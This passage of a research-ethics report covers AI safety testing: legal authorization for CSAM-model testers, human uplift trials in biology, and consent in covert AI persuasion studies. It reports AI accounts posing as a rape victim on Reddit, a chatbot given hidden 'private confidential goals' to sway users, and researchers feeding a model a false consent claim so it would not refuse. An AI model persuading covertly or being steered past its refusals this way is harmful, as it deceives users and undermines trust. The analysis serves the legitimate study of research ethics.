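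Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* provides a way around this. It allows the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, to make regulations that give authorized testers a defense to a list of offenses. The list also covers extreme pornography and sexual images made without consent. The power came into force on June 29, 2026, but a company that runs such a test can still be prosecuted until both Houses of Parliament approve the regulations and the minister then authorizes the company.

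The two sections that create the defense contain no duty to protect testers' health. They let the minister attach conditions to an authorization, change or withdraw it, charge fees and punish breaches with a fine. Ministers have promised more than the Act requires. The UK government announced the measure in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) and said it would bring together experts to help design safeguards, including support for researchers' wellbeing. In the House of Lords, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). AISI is to work on the conditions with the Home Office and outside experts.

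The UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that the minister can either put these conditions in the regulations or decide them administratively, and that Parliament doesn't vote on individual authorizations. It says the conditions are expected to be "technical in nature". If the welfare rules are left to each authorization, members of Parliament may never debate them. British law already requires employers to protect their employees' health as far as is reasonably practicable, but that general duty doesn't specify how long anyone may do this work or who should support them afterward.

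AISI expects the government to authorize only a small number of organizations. That keeps the material contained and limits how many people see it, but it may also concentrate the exposure on a few specialists, which daily limits are supposed to prevent. Secrecy rules could isolate them further. The conditions of authorization should therefore state that testers may talk to a therapist about the effects of the work, cap their exposure, and let anyone leave the project without losing pay.

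If the government includes such conditions, these testers will have a protection that other red-teamers lack. An employer that ignores the rules could lose its authorization, and with it the legal right to run the tests.

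## How are people protected in studies of whether AI helps novices do dangerous things?

Researchers who want to know whether AI would help a novice make a biological weapon can't ask anyone to make one, so they give volunteers a harmless proxy task. Volunteers in these human uplift studies therefore face less physical danger than a rider on a crash sled, but they may still spend weeks in a laboratory with almost no guidance, following advice from a chatbot that is sometimes wrong.

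### Why not just test the model?

Developers usually check a model for dangerous knowledge with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that needs no volunteers. On one benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, the best model beat 94 percent of expert virologists, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

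A model that can answer an expert's question may be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write many benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may ask vaguely and fail to notice a wrong answer. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A benchmark can also underestimate how much models help, because someone who questions several of them for hours may get more out of them than a single answer reveals.

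Red-teaming leaves a similar gap. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, observe that these exercises end once the model has produced something harmful, so nobody learns whether a person could have acted on it, or could have found the same thing with a search engine. They recommend comparing people who have ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people who have both. The uplift ratio is then:

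*U* = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

If 20 percent of people finish a task with AI and 10 percent finish without it, *U* is 2. If nobody finishes without AI and somebody does with it, *U* is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would give the model the highest level of scrutiny because it appears to have made an impossible task possible. An infinite *U* is unreliable in small studies. If AI made no difference and everyone had a 5 percent chance of success, about one in four studies with ten people in each group would still have at least one success with AI and none without it.

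### Eight weeks in a laboratory

When it appeared, the trial by Hong and colleagues was the largest to test in a physical laboratory whether AI helps novices. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience came to a site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked independently on five tasks, which ranged from measuring liquids accurately to growing cells and producing a harmless virus. Together, the tasks model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

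Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The uplift ratio was therefore 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This makes a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that should worry anyone, very unlikely for these models and tasks. The result doesn't rule out a smaller benefit from AI.

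AI helped more with partial progress. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The trial had too few successes to answer its main question well. The researchers expected 18.8 percent of people to finish without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the actual completion rate, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Under the National Research Council's rule for pesticide studies, which requires a study to have enough participants to answer its question, this would be an ethical problem as well as a statistical one. But the planners had run pilot tests, and outside forecasters were also too optimistic, so the review board had no obvious reason to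 object.

Recording how far each person gets is a better remedy than running a bigger trial, because it yields more information from every volunteer. A bigger trial would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many novices in the laboratory, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

### Who checked what

Hong and colleagues describe these protections:

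- Advarra, a commercial IRB, approved the protocol and every amendment.
- An institutional biosafety committee, the kind of body that reviews work with biological materials, was involved.
- Participants completed safety training online and in person before they began.
- The bacteria and the virus were of kinds that don't cause disease, and the human cells had tested negative for human pathogens.
- The researchers kept the tasks biologically and chemically separate, so that participants could not join them into a route to something dangerous.
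- People could decline or withdraw without penalty and keep their pay for the time they had spent.
- An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security commented on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing, and authorized publication.

An IRB is good at judging consent and payment, but its members may not know which chemicals a beginner should never mix. A biosafety committee knows those hazards. Neither is well placed to decide whether a published result would help an attacker, which is a risk to the public rather than to the participants.

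The biosafety review was probably required, because a Cambridge ordinance applies federal guidelines on recombinant DNA to private laboratories. The IRB review was probably voluntary, since private organizations funded the trial. The paper names the biosafety committee only in its acknowledgments, so another team reading it can't tell what the committee examined or changed.

Two of the advisory board's ten members represented funders. One of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies whose models the trial tested. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. They don't say the same about publication, which the board authorized. There is no sign that anyone tried to suppress the results, and because the team had registered the trial in advance, outsiders could have noticed if they never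 appeared. But if AI had tripled the success rate, a representative of the companies' industry body would have helped decide whether to publish that result. Funders' representatives could advise on what is dangerous to print without taking part in the decision to publish.

### What the trial asked of participants

The researchers used monitoring software to track which programs participants used and for how long, and they kept participants' searches and conversations with the AI. They recorded only during study hours and on computers and phones that the study provided, a sensible limit that kept the software off people's own devices. Participants worked under pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf". Even so, eight weeks of searches about producing viruses could look bad out of context, so a consent form should state who can see the records and when the team will delete them.

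Participants received no training on the equipment beyond safety training. Each task gave them a goal but no method, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They couldn't email or message anyone for help during sessions, and they agreed not to study the subject at home. These rules simulate a novice working alone, but they also remove the experienced colleague who normally stops a beginner from making a bad mistake.

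The AI models had their safety classifiers switched off. A determined attacker might get around these filters, which block answers about weapons and other dangerous subjects, so leaving them on could have hidden the uplift that the researchers wanted to measure. Switching them off probably added little physical danger for the participants, because a filter for weapons questions isn't designed to catch bad advice about a disinfectant. The models' ordinary errors matter more for participants' safety. Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. The usual result was a failed experiment, but with less carefully chosen materials it might have been an accident.

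Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol. Hourly pay suits a study that takes up to 156 hours, and participants who left early kept what they had earned. The bonus is harder to judge because the paper doesn't give its size. A modest bonus helps keep people in a long trial, and the results would mean less if many people left. But a large bonus gives someone who cuts a hand in the seventh week a reason to hide the injury. Researchers can remove that reason by promising the full bonus to anyone who leaves because of an injury.

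### Was anyone hurt?

Hong and colleagues don't say whether anyone was injured. They say the trial satisfies the 2025 CONSORT guidelines, a checklist for reporting randomized trials developed mainly for medicine. Under that checklist, researchers should report all harms in each group and explain how they looked for them.

The omission is odd in a trial whose participants spent some 22,000 hours in a laboratory. Cuts, splashes and broken glass are common enough in laboratories that even a complete absence of minor accidents would be worth reporting. It would also help to know whether any of the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions did so because of an accident or stress. The researchers did ask about effort and frustration, and the two groups gave similar answers.

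Even if nobody was hurt, the true risk to each person could be as high as about 2 percent. The next ethics committee would learn more from a record of near misses. For instance, if eleven people had reached for the wrong bottle, the committee would know to ask what was in the other bottles.

### Planning for beginners' mistakes

The Los Alamos pilot, in which ten employees tried to make bacteria produce the precursor of insulin, required more for safety than harmless ingredients. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a task is safe only if it uses nothing hazardous and no probable mistake can create a hazard. A task using two harmless liquids that become dangerous when mixed would fail this test, even if the instructions never call for mixing them. The rule suits novices because they are likely to make mistakes.

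Hong and colleagues may well have met this standard, but their paper doesn't show that they did. They classify the biological materials by risk but say little about what a confused participant could have done with everything else in a fully equipped laboratory.

At Los Alamos, staff also observed the participants to make sure they followed basic safety rules, and an expert helped anyone who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend constant observation in future studies. The expert's help benefited the volunteers but made the result harder to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge, because a real attacker might have no expert to ask. An observer can intervene for safety without explaining the science, so a trial can protect participants without compromising its result.

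During preparations for the pilot, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features. It frequently told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. This did no harm, but some laboratory machines do have red buttons, and a novice, who has no way of telling a confident error from good advice, might press one.

Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among five qualities of a good task. The second is that few people should be able to complete it without AI, since otherwise AI has no room to make a difference. Their own task lacked this second quality, because three of the five people without AI succeeded. To make a task harder, they suggest limiting the time, leaving out some materials or mislabeling samples.

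The last suggestion is hard to reconcile with their safety rule. Labels are the main safety information in a laboratory, and a volunteer who discovers that one is false may stop trusting the rest. A short deadline also encourages people to rush. Researchers who do mislabel samples should tell volunteers in advance that some labels may be wrong, and make sure that every container someone might confuse with the sample is harmless too.

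The laboratory's own review board approved the pilot. The board knows the building and its hazards, but its members work for the same employer as the researchers and the participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise that pay should neither coerce people nor leave them feeling indebted. An employee can feel indebted even without extra pay, so managers shouldn't learn who declined to take part.

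### The same question at a keyboard

Researchers can avoid laboratory accidents by keeping participants at a computer. Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 could program and typically did one long task each.

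Accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to more than 17 percent with it, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer. The increase is still a much clearer effect than Hong and colleagues found with AI models of the same period, and the review suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. AI working alone often did better than novices who used it, so some participants probably kept it from performing as well as it could.

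| | Hong and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 153, mostly undergraduates | 10 employees | 57, including paid staff |
| Setting | Laboratory, eight weeks | Laboratory, about three days per attempt | Computer, up to 13 hours per task |
| Ethics review | Commercial IRB | Employer's own board | None named in the ethics statement |
| Success with AI | 5.2% | 80% | Over 17% of answers |
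| Success without AI | 6.6% | 60% | About 5% of answers |

The protections that Zhang and colleagues describe mostly concern information. Participants had to keep personal details out of their notes and agree not to share the questions. The ethics statement does not name a review board. A board might have had few concerns, since the main burden was probably tedium and frustration, which AI seemed to increase. But two months of work is not a brief intervention, and most of those who did the written tasks were hourly staff, who may find it harder than outsiders to refuse.

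Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model could deter attackers better by giving plausible but wrong answers than by refusing, because someone who is refused knows to look elsewhere. This safeguard would have to be tested, but testing it in a laboratory would be risky because participants would be following instructions that the developers had deliberately made wrong. Such a trial should be run only on computers unless the researchers have checked every false answer that the model might give.

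### Newer models and other fields

Developers have replaced the models in these studies several times since 2025, and each new model raises the question again. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial by the AI developer Reflection. Participants wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon, using either a pre-release version of Reflection's Beam model or a rival model, Kimi K3, without knowing which. They had no access to a laboratory, and nobody tested the plans. The comparison was meant to show what releasing Beam would add to the models already available, so it did not measure how much either model helps compared with the internet alone. Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and says that it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

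Asking participants to write a plan instead of working with harmless bacteria moves risk from them to the public. Writing a plan can't injure them, but the plan itself may be dangerous.

Governments have done some of this work too. Besides the Los Alamos pilot, Hong and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute as one of the few groups to have studied hands-on laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic. The trial found no evidence of uplift, but it was so small that it was unlikely to find much.

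In cybersecurity, Vaccaro and colleagues list a trial in which 62 volunteers from inside Meta attempted a hacking challenge with and without Llama 3, an AI model from 2024. The model made no significant difference. A cybersecurity trial can be much more realistic than a biology trial, because researchers can build an isolated copy of a company's network with the same software and flaws. Participants risk little beyond their time. But realism is still a concern. One researcher who was running such a study asked, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" An attacker on a practice network doesn't have to fear arrest, and the network may have no one defending it.

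### The safer the task, the less it shows

Nearly every protection in the trial by Hong and colleagues also removed part of the threat being studied. The tasks were separate, so nobody had to combine them into one project. The team supplied the laboratory and materials, so nobody had to obtain them without attracting attention. The virus was harmless, and the team had simplified the DNA work. Hong and colleagues therefore caution that their results don't show whether participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project alone.

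Of these changes, the free materials and ready-made laboratory made the work easier than an attacker's would be, while the ban on homework and the fixed end date made it harder. So nobody can adjust the 5.2 percent up or down to get an estimate for a real attack.

To choose better proxies, Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring each task on features such as complexity, required expertise and tools, then calculating how similar the proxy is to the dangerous task. Researchers would also check how well uplift on one task predicts uplift on others, and trust a proxy only within the range of similarity where those predictions had been accurate.

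This would improve on intuition, but it can't fully solve the problem. Confirming that a proxy predicts uplift on the dangerous task would require measuring uplift on that task, which the proxy is meant to avoid. Researchers can test predictions among safe tasks and hope that the pattern holds for the dangerous ones. The proposed standard of proof is also unclear. In the main text, the proxy must explain at least 25 percent of the variation in the other task, but in the appendix a correlation of 0.25 is enough, which corresponds to only about 6 percent. In the worked example, a proxy has an 88 percent chance of being valid, but the numbers behind that figure are illustrative.

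Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Several were concerned about whether their tasks were realistic. One added that researchers can study only a few routes to a harmful outcome, so finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Interviewees suggested a shared library of tasks, with experts judging in advance how well each task represents the threat. The library could also protect participants if it recorded the accidents each task had caused.

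The trade-off sets a limit on how safe a task should be. A task so remote from the threat that no result would change anyone's decision wastes the volunteers' time and exposes them to some risk for nothing. Before the trial begins, an ethics committee could ask the researchers to write down what they or the developer would do if the uplift were large, and what they would do if it were small. The trial isn't worth running if the two answers are the same.

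### Stand-ins for attackers

The participants are proxies too. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use students, professionals or experts, who have different motives. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, half of the novices came from biological fields, and participants who took a reasoning test scored about 115 on average, compared with a typical population score of 100. They were convenient to recruit and probably capable, but they had only four hours of AI training and no motive to harm anyone.

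*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. They are also safer in a laboratory. A trial that recruited them could therefore be more informative and less risky, although its results wouldn't apply to an untrained attacker.

Researchers could imitate an attacker's determination by paying participants for success. Paskov and colleagues point out that this also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat by using AI. The effect would be worse in a laboratory, where people who stand to lose money may rush, skip a safety step or hide a spill. Participants paid by the hour are less determined, but they have less reason to take chances.

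Cheating also creates a small conflict between getting good data and treating participants fairly. Some interviewees would monitor the comparison group and remove anyone who broke the rules. Others proposed letting people admit after the study, without penalty, that they had used AI. This is easier on participants and may well produce more honest answers. When Hong and colleagues asked at the end of their trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

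### Studies that stay secret

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people about 16 studies. Nine of the studies were public, four were under review, and their researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. The true share of unpublished studies is probably higher, because only 16 of the 53 people contacted agreed to talk, and only one of them worked for an AI company.

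Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of which tasks novices failed could help someone choose an easier route. But secrecy can also conceal how researchers treated their participants. One interviewee complained that developers' published summaries often omit whether people had a day or a week for the task, or whether it was a multiple-choice exam or an intensive planning exercise. Vaccaro and colleagues had the same difficulty, as the developer had not given the number of participants in four of the nine evaluations in their table.

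Paskov and colleagues describe a possible compromise: letting qualified readers see sensitive details that the public can't. Information about the participants' welfare rarely needs to be restricted in this way. A developer can report how many people took part, who reviewed the study, how much participants earned, how many withdrew and how many were hurt, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Funders and journals could require developers to publish this information even when the methods remain secret.

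Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes host a confidential register, where independent reviewers would examine each study's methods before the researchers collect any data. The proposal is about good statistics, but the same reviewers could check the plans for obtaining consent and handling injuries. They could also notice when two developers are about to put separate groups of novices through the same test.

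### Should participants know what the task stands for?

Someone who agrees to grow cells for eight weeks may not realize that the researchers want to know whether people like them could make a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues report obtaining written consent but don't say what they told participants about the threat. In the trial by Reflection, the task itself made the threat hard to miss. Zhang and colleagues referred to "biosecurity tasks" in a questionnaire that people with AI completed after each task, so those participants learned at least that the tasks concerned biosecurity.

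One reason not to tell participants what a study is testing is that knowing could change how they behave. Some might hold back or leave, and others might show off. Researchers may also worry about telling 153 strangers which harmless skills can be combined into a dangerous one.

The second worry matters little if the team intends to publish. Participants in the Cambridge trial could read in February 2026 that the tasks modeled the production of a virus, so not telling them earlier would only have delayed their finding out. The first worry is more serious, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. Unlike some experiments on AI persuasion, an uplift study can also work well when participants know its purpose.

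There is a stronger case for telling volunteers that the study is about dangerous uses of AI. The Common Rule requires researchers to explain the purpose of a study, and "learning how people use AI in a laboratory" is true but leaves out what many volunteers would most want to know. Some may object to helping an AI company show that its product is safe enough to release. A foreign student or someone hoping for a security clearance may not want a record of having practiced these skills in such a study. Volunteers can't weigh these concerns if they are told only about the laboratory tasks.

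Researchers can get proper consent without explaining everything at the start. Before people sign, researchers can tell them that the study tests whether AI could help someone misuse biology, that the tasks and materials are harmless, and that the AI may answer questions it would normally refuse. Researchers can withhold exactly how the tasks correspond to a threat until the last session, when they should explain it and let participants withdraw their chat logs and searches.

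## Can people consent to a test that is hidden from them?

Volunteers in an uplift study can know nearly everything about it beforehand and still produce useful data, but that isn't true in a test of covert manipulation. If researchers announce that a chatbot will spend the next month trying to turn participants against a policy, they learn how well people resist manipulation they have been warned about, while the danger they want to measure comes from a chatbot whose aims are hidden.

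### Four ways to ask, or not to ask

Researchers can tell people everything, get their agreement in advance to be misled, tell them part of the truth first and the rest afterward (debriefing), or have a review board waive consent. The table compares the conditions in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) with those in the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017).

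| Approach | What people know beforehand | Common Rule | Psychologists' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Purpose, procedures and risks | The normal requirement | The normal requirement |
| Agreement to be deceived | That researchers will mislead them or leave them unaware of the purpose | Exempt if the intervention is brief and harmless; otherwise a board must approve the altered consent | Allowed if the study's value justifies it and no honest method would work |
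| Partial disclosure with debriefing | Some of the truth | A board may alter consent on five conditions | The same test wherever the omission amounts to deception |
| Waiver | Possibly nothing | A board may waive consent on the same five conditions | Allowed if distress or harm is unlikely, for a few kinds of study or where other rules permit it |

The five conditions are:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
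- researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or alteration;
- if they use identifiable information, they could not practicably use it in any other form;
- the waiver or alteration will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare;
- people will receive further relevant information afterward, "whenever appropriate".

The last condition lets the board decide whether a debriefing is needed. Oddly, a board that alters consent must still make sure that people get the information a reasonable person would want before deciding, while a board that waives consent can drop that requirement too. Read strictly, the rule makes it easier to run a hidden test on people who were never asked than on people who agreed to something vague.

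The psychologists' code requires researchers to explain the deception as early as is feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and to let people withdraw their data. It also forbids deceiving people about research that can reasonably be expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) adds that researchers should not deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. Taken literally, this would rule out most tests of covert manipulation, because many people would refuse if they knew. Researchers could address this by asking people in advance whether they are willing to take part without knowing everything.

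Universities disagree about whether withholding information counts as deception. Radford University's *Deception or Incomplete Disclosure in Research* (2024) reserves the word for giving people false information. The University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* lets a study with incomplete disclosure qualify as exempt without any advance agreement. A federal advisory committee takes a stricter view in recommendations published by HHS (2017). In one example, diners agree to fill in a survey without knowing that researchers are varying whether the restaurant suggests a tip. Nobody lies to them, but the committee still calls this deception. It accepts the study as exempt partly because the diners know that something is being kept from them. The regulation's phrase "unaware of or misled" supports the committee's view.

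### Reddit users who thought they were arguing with people

People on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to comment on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025, according to their abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

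The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the first, the AI received only the post. In the second, it also received the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the post's author, which another model inferred from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. In the third, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 drafts, selected one by knockout tournament, and posted it after a delay of 10 minutes to 3 hours. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

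Post authors gave deltas to 17 percent of the comments in the first condition, 18 percent in the second and 9 percent in the third, compared with about 3 percent of comments by people. Someone may give a delta only to acknowledge a good argument, so these figures don't show how many people changed their minds for long.

Nobody had told the Reddit users that they were part of an experiment. Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the researchers told the profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent". This was false, and the researchers presumably included it so that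 the model would not refuse.

The abstract says that the university's ethics committee approved the study. According to the university, however, the committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding, and Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers didn't follow it. An American IRB could have refused approval or made it conditional on those changes.

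The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication, discipline the researchers and issue a public apology, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. The moderators told the forum's users in late April, after more than a month of exchanges with the researchers, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

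The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important. BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment* quotes the moderators' reply that a ban on publication would discourage others from running similar experiments. After the public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing legal demands, and the committee promised stricter review and coordination with online communities before future experiments. The preliminary abstract still circulates, so the results are public but hard to check.

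### Could a board have waived consent?

The Common Rule's five conditions are a useful test of the Zurich study, although the rule did not govern it. The researchers had a fair argument that the risk was low, since people on this forum ask strangers to challenge their views. But that argument applies much better to the reasoning in the comments than to the invented life stories. A rape survivor who takes comfort or advice from a supposed fellow survivor has reason to feel wronged on learning that the person was invented.

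The researchers also argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. That is true of a label on each comment, but not obviously of a notice from the moderators that AI accounts might take part over the next few months, with a way to opt out. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. They might well have refused this study, but the possibility of refusal doesn't make it impracticable to ask.

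Another option was to work from a downloaded copy of the forum, as OpenAI had done to test its models' persuasiveness. This method can't show how the original author would react, which was the main attraction of the live experiment, but it deceives nobody on the forum.

The study does worst on rights and welfare. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and users could reasonably rely on that when they wrote about themselves. Retraction Watch quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, calling the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". There have been worse experiments, including some in this report's history of crash testing, but the volunteers in those crash tests knew they were being tested.

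### A chatbot with confidential goals

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited registered voters who agreed to take part in a study. The participants first spent four weeks getting used to a general-purpose chatbot that the researchers had built. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks:

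- 1,422 people used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions;
- 1,106 used the ordinary version throughout;
- 632 used the ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

The instructions, headed "Private confidential goals", told the model to mention UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. About 60 percent of the first group saw at least one mention. Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

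At the start, participants gave informed consent after learning how long the study would last, what it paid, how to begin, and that they might encounter persuasive information. The disclosures that Velez and colleagues list don't include the topic or the possibility that the assistant itself would do the persuading. This consent process falls between two of the approaches in the table, because it warns people about persuasion but doesn't clearly say that the researchers will conceal it. A participant could easily have expected a persuasive article in one of the surveys.

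Yale and Columbia universities both deemed the study exempt. Velez and colleagues don't give the category, but the exemption for benign behavioral interventions would not fit well. The federal advisory committee recommends that such an intervention take no more than a few hours, all on one day. It excludes from the exemption a study that plays music in nursing home rooms every night for two weeks, although it considers the music benign. The universities could reply that the persuasion was very brief. The chatbot's sentences about UBI came to a median of 54 words per conversation, and participants had two or three such conversations on average. A private grant paid for the study, so the universities may have been free to use their own categories.

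The researchers had planned for more than those small doses, however, and expected nearly every participant in the first group to encounter the arguments. When only a third had done so after five weeks, they added an economics news story and conversation starters for all three groups to create more openings for the arguments. In an earlier test on crowdworkers, open conversations with the same models had moved opinions on UBI by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. An ethics board has to judge a study by the effect it might reasonably have, so a weaker result than expected doesn't make the original plan less risky.

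A preliminary experiment on the same platform deserved more scrutiny than the main one. For nine days in July 2026, Velez and colleagues paid 4,423 participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which followed one of two hidden instructions, assigned at random. One told it to give a balanced account of social media's effects on mental health. The other told it to argue that social media is beneficial and not to volunteer harms or risks. A parent might act on that advice, whereas almost nobody has a decision to make about UBI.

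If a user mentioned distress or a crisis, the researchers required the model to stop advocating, respond to the person's situation and point them to help. The platform also alerted the team instantly to unsafe conversations. The team could only provide this protection if it could read what people told the chatbot, so a consent form for such a study should be at least as clear about monitoring as about persuasion.

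The paper doesn't mention a debriefing after either experiment. Under the psychologists' code, which doesn't bind political scientists, participants should have had an explanation by the end of data collection and a chance to withdraw their data.

### Does a warning spoil the experiment?

Velez and colleagues acknowledge that participants knew they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more resistant. But participants in the open conversation had read the same consent form, and the conversation still moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. A general warning given months earlier doesn't seem to protect people much. The crowdworkers moved further, which could mean that the warning had some effect, or only that the crowdworkers were a different kind of group.

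Researchers could measure this directly by giving half the participants the vague wording and the other half a plain statement that, at some point, the assistant may try to change their opinion without telling them. If both groups respond alike, researchers will have no excuse for using the vague wording in later studies. If the plain statement reduces the effect, they will at least know how much to adjust their results.

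### "They meet it every day anyway"

Defenders of hidden tests can argue that advertisers, campaigners and bots already try to influence people without asking, so a researcher who does the same adds little risk. This matters legally because the definition of minimal risk compares a study's risks with those of daily life. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report made a similar argument about the Zurich study, saying that it may not have made things significantly worse if the forum was already full of automated manipulation.

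People probably don't encounter AI persuasion every day. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that it works outside experiments, although covert campaigns would be hard to spot. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic suggesting that only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concern elections or voting.

Political advertising is a better comparison because people see it often. Velez and colleagues compare the effect of their covert treatment to that of campaign advertisements on how voters see a candidate, which supports calling the risk minimal. But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models as openly persuasive chatbots in experiments with 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. The hidden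 treatment therefore passes the comparison with daily life more easily than the open one. Most people would probably still object more to the hidden one, so they evidently care about more than the size of the effect.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. People can usually recognize an advertisement, but the chatbot in the stealth experiment gave people reasons while hiding that someone had chosen those reasons to oppose their views. People normally take this into account when deciding how far to trust an argument.

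A researcher who exposes people to a risk must also justify doing so, even if they already face that risk in daily life. Pickpockets may work a railway station every day, but a researcher still may not lift passengers' wallets to see how many notice, even if everyone gets their wallet back. The researcher would be responsible for those thefts, though not for the others. The daily-life argument can show that a hidden test is unlikely to do much harm, but not that consent was unnecessary. The Common Rule reflects this by making minimal risk only the first of five conditions for waiving consent.

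### When the harm is attachment

Emotional reliance on a chatbot is harder to test safely than a political opinion because it builds up over weeks and may be worst in people who are already unwell. In a 2025 trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Cathy Fang and colleagues had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of conversation. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to do worse on all four, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

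Little about such a trial has to be secret. Researchers may want to hide which version they expect to be the most habit-forming, but dependence is a foreseeable risk and belongs in the consent form. A version designed to make people attached shouldn't count as a benign intervention. The federal advisory committee describes an imaginary study in which students who have agreed to some concealment use a fake dating app and are always rejected. It does not consider this intervention benign, because many students would feel shame both at the rejection and when they learned the truth.

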